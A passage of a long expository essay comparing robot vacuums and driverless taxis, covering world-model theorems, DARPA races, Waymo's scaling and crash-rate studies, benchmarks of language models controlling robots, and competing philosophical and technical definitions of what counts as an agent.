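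*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random and may see only part of the state. With random actions, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options of an either-or goal already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door sill at a depth of 101, with a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 6.8 to about 11 percentage points.

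These theorems conflict with the strongest reading of Brooks's slogan. An agent that is competent at a wide range of long tasks must acquire a world model, even if its designers never gave it one. But the theorems show only that the information is present in how the agent chooses its actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show the agent uses this information to plan.

The boundary in the definitions is sharp, since a goal either has more than one step or doesn't, but the amount an investigator is guaranteed to learn grows gradually from almost nothing. At a depth of 2, the guarantee allows an error of up to 68 percentage points, which is worse than the maximum error of 50 points from always guessing 50%.

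Neither theorem applies to the early Roomba, because it has one built-in task and can't take on others. Neither gives a result for a robot running Bug1 either. The robot can accept any target, so it isn't short-sighted in the second theorem's sense, but each target is a single goal, and the first theorem guarantees nothing at a depth of 1. A mapping vacuum told to clean the kitchen, then the hall, and then return to its charger is working at a depth of about 3, where the first theorem's guarantee is still very weak. An engineer can learn far more about whether that vacuum has a world model by inspecting its map than by applying the theorem.

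## From cleaning a room to driving in a city

A mapping vacuum plans its route on a map of rooms that stay the same while it works. A driverless taxi also plans on a map, but it drives through streets full of people who move around and change what they do when they see it coming. If a hard boundary separates the two machines, we should be able to find it by comparing their parts.

### Which parts carry over

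| Component | Mapping vacuum | Driverless taxi | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | laser scanner or camera, bumper | cameras, radar, lidar with many beams | range and detail |
| Localisation | compares readings with a map it builds itself | compares readings with a map its operator prepared | scale |
| Detecting and tracking | marks squares as occupied, may recognise a few objects | follows the position, speed and type of each road user | matching readings to road users |
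| Prediction | treats things as staying where they are | estimates where each road user may go next | a new component |
| Planning | a short route over free squares | a route through the streets and a path for the next few seconds | other people react to the plan |
| Falling back | stops | finds a safe place to stop, or contacts staff | stopping can be dangerous |

The taxi needs longer-range sensors mainly because it is faster. A machine that moves at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

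*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

to stop. A vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, stops within 20 centimetres. A car that reacts equally fast and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 85 metres at 105. The vacuum can find a chair leg by bumping into it, but the taxi has to detect a pedestrian while she is still dozens of metres away.

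The taxi localises itself in almost the same way as the vacuum, by repeatedly correcting its predicted position against a map. This is easier for the taxi in one respect, because its operator usually surveys the streets in advance, while the vacuum has to build its map as it goes.

Tracking applies the same cycle of prediction and correction to other road users. Suppose the program last placed a cyclist 20.0 metres ahead of the stationary taxi, riding away at 5 metres a second. A tenth of a second later, it predicts she will be at 20.5 metres. If the lidar now detects one bicycle-sized object at 20.6 metres and another at 23, the program assigns the first reading to her and corrects its estimates of her position and speed. The vacuum's occupancy grid needs no such matching, because when a cat crosses the room, one square simply empties and another fills. The taxi's program also has to keep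 track of a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a van, since she may step out on the other side.

The vacuum's program has no equivalent of the taxi's prediction component. The vacuum can number the free squares outwards from its charger because they stay free whichever way it goes. Choosing which streets to take is a similar problem, but joining a busy road is different because whether another driver makes room depends partly on whether the taxi starts to move over. If the taxi's program assumes that other drivers will carry on as they are, it may never find a gap, and if it assumes that they will all brake, it may cause a crash. The program therefore has to consider the taxi's possible actions together with other people's likely responses.

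A driverless taxi can't deal with trouble the way a vacuum does either. A vacuum can stop and beep, because it is harmless when it isn't moving. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash, so even with a failed sensor the taxi has to drive well enough to reach a safe place. Cars run by Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, can also contact staff for more information about an unusual scene.

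### From an empty desert to moving traffic

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. The first two mostly tested components that a mapping vacuum also has, and the third added traffic.

In March 2004 the agency set a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went the furthest, a little over 7 miles, before getting stuck at a hairpin bend. In October 2005, Stanford University's Stanley won on a 132-mile desert course in just under seven hours, and four other vehicles also finished. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than Sandstorm had the year before.

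The desert courses had no ordinary traffic, and the teams received a list of coordinates, so Stanley's main problem was to find drivable ground quickly enough. Bumps tilted the car, which changed where its laser beams hit the ground and could make a flat road look like an obstacle. The Stanford team, led by Sebastian Thrun, wrote software that allowed for this error and tuned it with recordings of a person driving over safe ground. The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which limited Stanley to about 25 miles an hour. To look further ahead, the software learned the colours of ground the lasers had measured as flat, then searched the camera picture for more ground like it.

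A race with a finishing line can make gradual progress look like a jump in performance, as with the increase from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months. If a vehicle has the same chance of a race-ending failure in every mile, and fails once in 10 miles on average, its probability of completing 132 miles is about 2 in a million. That probability rises to 7% at one failure in 50 miles, 52% at one in 200, and 88% at one in 1,000. A team that keeps reducing its failure rate can therefore seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeed.

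The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air force base in California. The vehicles had six hours to drive about 60 miles under California's traffic rules, sharing the streets with each other and dozens of cars with human drivers. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won at an average of about 14 miles an hour. Its software tracked the other vehicles and estimated where each would be over the next few seconds. At a four-way stop, a rule written by the engineers made it wait for every vehicle that had arrived before it. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so Boss had much less to deal with than a city taxi does.

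Even so, a car from MIT and one from Cornell collided at low speed. The Cornell car had stopped, then started moving again as the MIT car was passing it. A robot vacuum treats everything as a fixed obstacle, and MIT's program had treated the slow car in much the same way.

### From hand-written rules to learned driving

Boss's engineers wrote separate modules for detecting vehicles, predicting their movements and choosing manoeuvres, and each module passed a short summary to the next. This makes mistakes fairly easy to trace, because engineers can check each summary. But the summaries leave out information. If the detector passes on only that a pedestrian is standing 12 metres away, the planner can't take into account that she is looking at her phone. Hand-written rules also need more and more exceptions. The rule for four-way stops, for example, needs one for a driver who waves the car through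 and another for an ambulance that doesn't stop.

Over time, engineers replaced many of these modules with trained networks, first for detection, then for prediction and planning. Some recent systems use a single network to turn sensor readings into a planned path. The idea is older than the DARPA races. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon learned to steer a van from a 30 by 32 pixel camera image by imitating a human driver.

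Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo measured how learned driving improves with the amount of computing used in training (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Their models treat predicting other road users and planning the car's own path as the same task. A model takes a record of the last 5 seconds, including the positions and speeds of road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It builds each path from a sequence of short movements, as a language model builds a sentence from words. Each movement depends on everyone's earlier ones, so if a cyclist slows down in a predicted future, the car behind her can slow down too. Running the model repeatedly produces many possible futures.

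The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on almost 450,000 hours of driving by people. The training program penalised each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what the road user really did. The penalty is 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. For the best model at each amount of computing, *C*, the average penalty, *L*, closely followed the curve

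*L* = *a* ÷ *C*ᵏ + *F*,

where *a*, *k* and *F* are constants. The first term shrinks by the same proportion every time the computing doubles. *F* is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. People are never completely predictable, so some floor is inevitable, but the researchers suggest that part of theirs may come from limited data or from details missing from the input.

The distance between predicted and actual paths also fell steadily, both for the closest of 12 representative predictions and for the probability-weighted average of all 12.

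But earlier studies had found that models that predicted recorded journeys well often didn't drive well. In a recording, the car goes where its human driver took it, whatever the model outputs. When the model is driving, its output affects where the car goes next, so a small steering error can lead to a larger one. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted their models to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulated scenes, with a new action every tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or travelled a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures decreased as computing increased, following the same kind of curve.

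None of these measures shows a jump from incompetent to competent driving. However, the largest computing budget was at most a few hundred times the smallest, and the researchers caution that establishing a law for the distance errors would take a much wider range of budgets. An average over many scenes could also hide a sudden improvement in rare scenes.

The researchers also found that the best driving models had about a fiftieth as many weights as a language model trained with the same amount of computing, but were trained on more examples. They suggest that this is partly because a model needs a great deal of data to learn the less common kinds of driving.

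### Rare events and crash rates

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once in 77 years. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week according to EVwire, would meet one about four times a week.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts are:

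| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These are Waymo's own figures, but they come from crash reports that it has to file with federal regulators. They use the method of a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

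The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately estimated Waymo's crash rate, counting only crashes serious enough that people would probably have reported them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate over about 50 million driverless miles at 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo reports a larger reduction, but the IIHS figure includes less serious crashes, where Waymo's advantage may be smaller.

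Airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes, which suggests that empty cars don't explain the difference. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and an empty taxi has no occupants to injure, but its airbags deploy whether or not it is carrying anyone.

The type of crash makes a larger difference. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This is probably because a machine's safety record partly depends on how other people drive. A careful driver can avoid running a red light but can do much less about an inattentive driver behind.

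A low average crash rate doesn't show that the cars can handle every situation. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from all its freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and had filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles before it resumed them in July. The November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but the state cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also paused freeway driving elsewhere, having previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating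 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars have also had problems with school buses, and in October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is built for. The crash comparison covers only some of these conditions. It leaves out freeways, and the cities it includes get hardly any snow. The figures also come from cars that had help from remote staff. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, so the crash rates don't show how well the software would drive without it.

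### How many miles would show fewer deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. Even hundreds of millions of miles may be too few.

In 2024, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. If driverless cars had the same death rate, the probability of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles would be *e* to the power of −1.2*m*. This probability falls to 5% when 1.2*m* reaches 3.0, after about 250 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, that would be good evidence that its death rate was lower. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

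Waymo has driven about that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The Waymo wasn't to blame, but a comparison that counts deaths regardless of fault has to include the crash. Human drivers at the national rate would have about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles, with a 16% chance of having one or none. A fleet with one death needs about 395 million miles to reach the same standard of evidence as a fleet with none at 250 million.

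The required distance grows quickly if driverless cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. The table below shows roughly how far a fleet would have to drive for an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is lower, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| True death rate of the fleet | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | 530 million | 6.4 | 1.3 |
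| 50% lower | 1.7 billion | 20 | 10 |
| 20% lower | 12 billion | 144 | 115 |

At 4 million miles a week, 12 billion miles would take almost 60 years. The software would change many times in that period, and a good record for old versions doesn't guarantee that the latest one is safe. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark for city taxis, since it includes freeways and country roads.

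Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate shows up sooner. The gap between 3 crashes and an expected 58 is far too large to be luck. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation was, but they concern deaths directly and don't require waiting for more of them.

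### Changing the controller and keeping the body

Most machines in the series have a controller designed for their own body and job, but engineers can now connect a very general controller to a very simple body.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a wheeled robot built on iRobot's Create 3, a base much like a robot vacuum's. The robot had a camera, a lidar scanner and ready-made software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model received pictures and a map, and chose commands such as driving forward, turning, or going to a point on the map. The overall job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers tested this in six tasks, with five attempts per model at each. Three people who didn't know the office's layout did the same tasks, using the same commands through a web page.

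| Controller | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% |

In one task, the person waiting for the butter had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to detect this and ask where the person was. People succeeded in every attempt and the models in none. When the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, the models succeeded in 10% of attempts and people in 67%. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. When the researchers limited each movement to 4 metres, the models often picked points in a straight line towards the destination, even if a wall was in the way. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, did worse overall than the general-purpose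 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The robot also drove off some stairs when a language model moved it closer to photograph them as a warning. A bump-and-turn vacuum usually avoids this with a simple rule for drops. The language model could read a label about refrigeration and work out which bag probably held the butter, which no such vacuum can do, but it was less reliable at staying off the stairs.

The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and newer ones have since controlled robots that are harder to operate. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected several models to simulated and real robots in different ways, and found that how a model was connected mattered as much as which model it was. When models had to move a simulated robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, even though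 the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated its next command. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

Models did much better when they only had to choose a direction and speed, and a separately trained program handled the leg movements. On eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Models still had trouble keeping track of where the robot was and remembering the layout of a space.

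In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. As in Butter-Bench, the models were not built for one particular robot. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) went further in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, controlling robots with an unmodified agent framework from software engineering.

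Delay is still a serious obstacle to using such a controller in traffic. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models are slow to issue commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds. A specialised driving program can't answer questions about other subjects, but it can choose a new action every tenth of a second, or about every 1.4 metres at that speed. A vacuum can therefore have a more general controller than a taxi, so a boundary between the two kinds of controller need not separate vacuums from taxis.

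### How much of the difference is reliability

Driving in traffic differs in kind from cleaning a room in the limited sense that it requires a new mechanism, predicting people who react. But this difference doesn't neatly separate vacuums from cars. Stanley crossed a desert without having to predict traffic, while a small delivery robot on a busy pavement has to anticipate pedestrians. Machines with this mechanism can use it well or badly, and Baniodeh and colleagues found gradual improvement with no sign of a threshold.

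A much larger difference is how reliable each machine must be. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. At 20 miles an hour, that is about 240,000 hours of driving, or 27 years without a break. The owner of a robot vacuum might put up with one that gets stuck every 20 hours. Just to match human drivers, a driverless taxi would have to run about 12,000 times as long without such a crash as this vacuum runs without getting stuck.

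This is still a difference of degree, and it comes from the damage a failure can do. A 2.2-tonne car moving at 50 kilometres an hour has more than a million times the kinetic energy of a 3.5-kilogram vacuum at its normal speed. If an engineer put the taxi's software in a light cart that drove slowly around an empty car park, people could accept a far higher failure rate from the same software.

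## Tests for whether a machine is an agent

Researchers have proposed many definitions of "agent". Some include almost anything with an input and an output, while others exclude most robots. A driverless taxi has to be far more reliable than a robot vacuum, but reliability usually isn't why people call only the taxi an agent. Lifts are also very reliable, and hardly anyone calls them agents.

### Definitions that admit a thermostat

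Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Its best-known illustration is a vacuum world with two squares, each either clean or dirty. The vacuum senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can suck up dirt, move left, move right or do nothing. A short program can control it by making it suck if the square is dirty and move to the other square if not.

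Whether this program is any good depends on how we score it. If the vacuum earns a point for each clean square at every step, no program can be expected to do better. If it also loses a point for each move, it earns only one point a step by shuttling forever between two clean squares, while a vacuum that remembered both squares were clean and stopped would earn two. Calling the vacuum an agent prompts an engineer to ask what it senses, what it can do and how to score it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, quote the textbook's remark that the idea of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" rather than a strict way of sorting everything into agents and other things. Russell and Norvig add that we could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but this would hardly help us understand it.

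In *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993), the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham notes that we could describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking the switch as our way of telling it what we want. This description is coherent and predicts the switch's behaviour correctly, but Shoham says it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

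To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. Goals built in by a designer count as the machine's own agenda. They accept that a thermostat meets all these conditions. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it. A spell checker that works through a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as someone types might pass.

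An image classifier fails the test in the same way as the payroll program, while the vacuums and the taxi pass because their movements change what they sense next. Because the test depends mostly on this closed loop, it gives an odd result for the photocell switch. The switch fails while the photocell faces away from the lamp. If an installer turns the photocell towards the lamp, the switch only makes the lamp flicker, yet it comes closer to being an agent under this test.

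Poole and Mackworth's textbook treats purpose as an assumption that a modeller makes. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, they say that it may be appropriate to model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals, while for other applications a dog may just be part of the environment. They count a thermostat as an agent with a built-in preference for a pleasant temperature, though it arguably doesn't know it has one. They also include a diagnostic system that relies on people to enter its readings and carry out its advice. Franklin and Graesser would exclude that system, because they require that an agent not need anyone else to supply its input or use its output. Both definitions include the thermostat, but only Poole and Mackworth's includes a classifier that labels X-rays for a doctor.

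### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*, defining agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. They give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a water pipe. It fails the test because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm passes, because it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

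Their main worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing right gives it a chance of only 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. It will also choose left if the ice stays the same but the cheese is usually on the left.

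Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an experimental procedure. An investigator lists the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. A rule determines each variable. She changes one rule at a time and checks whether any other rule changes in response. Only the mouse's rule for choosing does, so the choice is a decision. To find the goal, she breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, for example through repeated trials, because a failure to adapt to an unexpected change in a single run would show nothing.

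If someone replaces the boiler that a thermostat controls with a cooler, the thermostat still switches on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off at 21. The cooler makes the room colder, so the temperature never reaches 21 and the cooler keeps running. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would probably have made it switch on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process would have produced a different program for a different world, even though the finished program won't change. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

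A finished image classifier also fails the test, because it labels a picture of a bicycle "bicycle" whatever anyone does with the label. The classifier and its training program together pass, because different rewards and penalties would have led to different weights. But including the process that created a system makes the test very permissive. Toolmakers would have designed hammers differently if nails had been made of glass, so a hammer together with its designers also passes, which seems to show only that the designers are agents.

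The test is much stricter if we leave the designers out, but a very simple machine can still pass it. An engineer could give the thermostat one extra bit of memory to record whether switching on makes the room warmer or colder. If the temperature moves away from the target for ten minutes after the thermostat switches on, the program flips the bit and reverses its rule. This thermostat would adapt if it were connected to a cooler, but few people would say that the extra bit made it an agent.

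Whether a mapping vacuum counts as an agent depends on what we change. If someone shuts the kitchen door, the vacuum can no longer reach its charger through the kitchen, so its program plans a route through the hall. If someone swaps the wires to its two wheels, a program that can't detect the swap will keep turning the vacuum the wrong way. A driverless taxi can likewise find a way round a closed street but might not cope with reversed steering. The simplest bump-and-turn vacuum follows the same rule regardless of what its turns achieve.

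Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. In a model with a boiler but no thermostat, it could therefore label the boiler as the decision-maker. When a person and a robot assistant share a single goal, the procedure also wrongly attributes all their decisions to one agent.

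### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge a system only by what it does. They turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation states how the system responds to each input. An "agent" explanation states what its goal is and assumes that it usually takes the best action for that goal. If an observer has no initial preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

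probability of being an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanations together gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device explanations gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations let each move depend on the last move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent explanations and about 1 in 77 million under the device explanations. The probability that it was an agent was therefore 99.9%. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the triangle also came out as an agent when it took 66 steps to get there instead of the minimum of 36.

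The device explanations were far better when the triangle ran in circles, and they were also better when it turned right each time it faced a wall. The turning rule is enough to explain the second behaviour, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. Neither kind of explanation worked well for a hundred random moves, though the calculation put the probability of a device at 92%.

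The first Roomba's core program is much like the wall-turning rule, so it would probably count as a device. A mapping vacuum that takes a short route to its charger from any room would probably count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge", because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

A machine can pass this test without memory or planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, includes a network that can play well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues say there is a strong case for explaining this network in terms of goals. A mechanical description would have to list a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The same reasoning arguably applies to an image classifier, which we can describe as trying to give each photograph the label a person would choose.

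The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The odds for this same path enormously favour the device explanations if agents have to keep one goal throughout, but enormously favour the agent explanations if agents can occasionally switch goals.

Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on actual behaviour could misclassify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that it can't work well for a system with very few possible behaviours, because a goal can't shorten a description that is already very short. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. As long as nobody replaces the boiler, the ordinary thermostat and the one with the extra bit can behave identically, so Orseau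 and colleagues' method can't separate them. Kenton and colleagues' test can, because it depends on what each would do with a cooler.

### How much depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure agency without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that all four conditions depend on the frame.

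We could treat the thermostat alone as the system or include the boiler. Kenton and colleagues found that whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in the model. Behaviour alone can't establish what a system's goal is, because a scoring rule that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with anything the system does. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A working thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule stays the same, so whether it adapts depends on whether adapting requires a new rule. Similarly, someone could describe the mapping vacuum's detour around a closed door as just its old program responding to a new input.

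Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but their argument doesn't require that. Speed also depends on a frame. It is a fact that a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage, and also a fact that the passenger is moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, once we draw the boundary around a finished thermostat and specify the swap from boiler to cooler, it is a fact that the thermostat keeps its rule. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, though they suggest predictive power might be one guide. That would rule out the rock's supposed goal, which adds nothing to what we can predict from the slope.

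### Minimum requirements and scores

Some researchers set minimum requirements for an agent and then score the machines that meet them. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that two papers at the same conference were both about "agents" but used the word to mean very different things. One paper's agents were language models that made medical decisions in a hierarchy, while the other's were programs that learned tasks such as hide and seek by trial and error.

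Bent proposes three requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and keep an up-to-date record of its environment that persists between interactions. Bent says basic classifiers fail because they only turn inputs into outputs. An ordinary thermostat also seems to fail, since it doesn't plan.

Systems that qualify then get a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. The "standard" robot vacuum in Bent's example stores a map, so it resembles the mapping vacuum.

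| Dimension | Robot vacuum's level | Bent's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | threshold | basic sensors, no sophisticated handling of objects |
| Complexity of goals | threshold | one cleaning goal, with simple steps such as recharging |
| Coherence over time | intermediate | stores a map, its cleaning history and the charger's location |
| Learning and adaptation | weakest of the five | can't improve with experience |
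| Autonomy | intermediate | works alone for long periods and handles basic errors |

A bump-and-turn vacuum doesn't plan, so it would probably fall below the minimum. The levels are illustrative judgements rather than measurements, and the scheme has some inconsistencies. For instance, Bent illustrates the lowest level of learning with a program that classifies documents, although basic classifiers don't qualify as agents.

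Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile each system by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and its generality, instead of giving a single verdict. They adapt their autonomy scale from one that engineers use for self-driving cars, and Waymo's car is one of the four systems they profile. They want to match oversight to the system, since a program that follows a fixed series of steps may need less monitoring than one that acts independently. Their general description of AI agents mentions action "across multiple domains", yet they also profile AlphaGo, which only plays Go. The profiles can therefore be useful even if people disagree about which systems count as agents.

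*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a minimum standard for agency that thermostats fail. An agent must have, at least in part, perception, standing commitments, a way of judging what matters in the present situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises its behaviour. A thermostat has a fixed threshold and a wired-in response, so it never judges what matters in the present situation.

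Ferreira treats who authorised the machine as a separate question. Someone who sets a thermostat gives it a task and can change or cancel that task. The thermostat is therefore a "delegated system", though not a delegated agent. A self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip, even though people often call such cars autonomous.

The judgement of what matters is the hardest of Ferreira's requirements to define. Unlike a rule, which picks out a fixed kind of event, a judgement takes the whole context into account. But an engineer could program a thermostat to heat the room at 19 degrees unless a window is open, then add exceptions for when nobody is home and when electricity is about to get cheaper. Each exception makes the response depend on more of the context, and none obviously turns the rule into a judgement. Since Ferreira accepts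 elements that are only partly present, someone still has to decide how much of each element a machine needs to count as an agent.

Adlam and colleagues set the most demanding test. Their agent must build a world model, use it to work out what alternative actions would lead to, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance of rain, and someone values exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is

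0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.

If taking the bus scores higher, she should take the bus.

A taxi whose program scores several routes and picks the best one passes. A mapping vacuum passes in a weaker sense, because its program compares squares by their distance from the charger. A taxi that uses a single network to turn sensor readings into a path might fail even if it drove exactly the same way, because the network might not compare any alternatives. Adlam and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and colleagues to support their view that capable agents need world models, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to compare actions. Watching a taxi drive may therefore not be enough to tell whether it passes.

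### How people rate these machines

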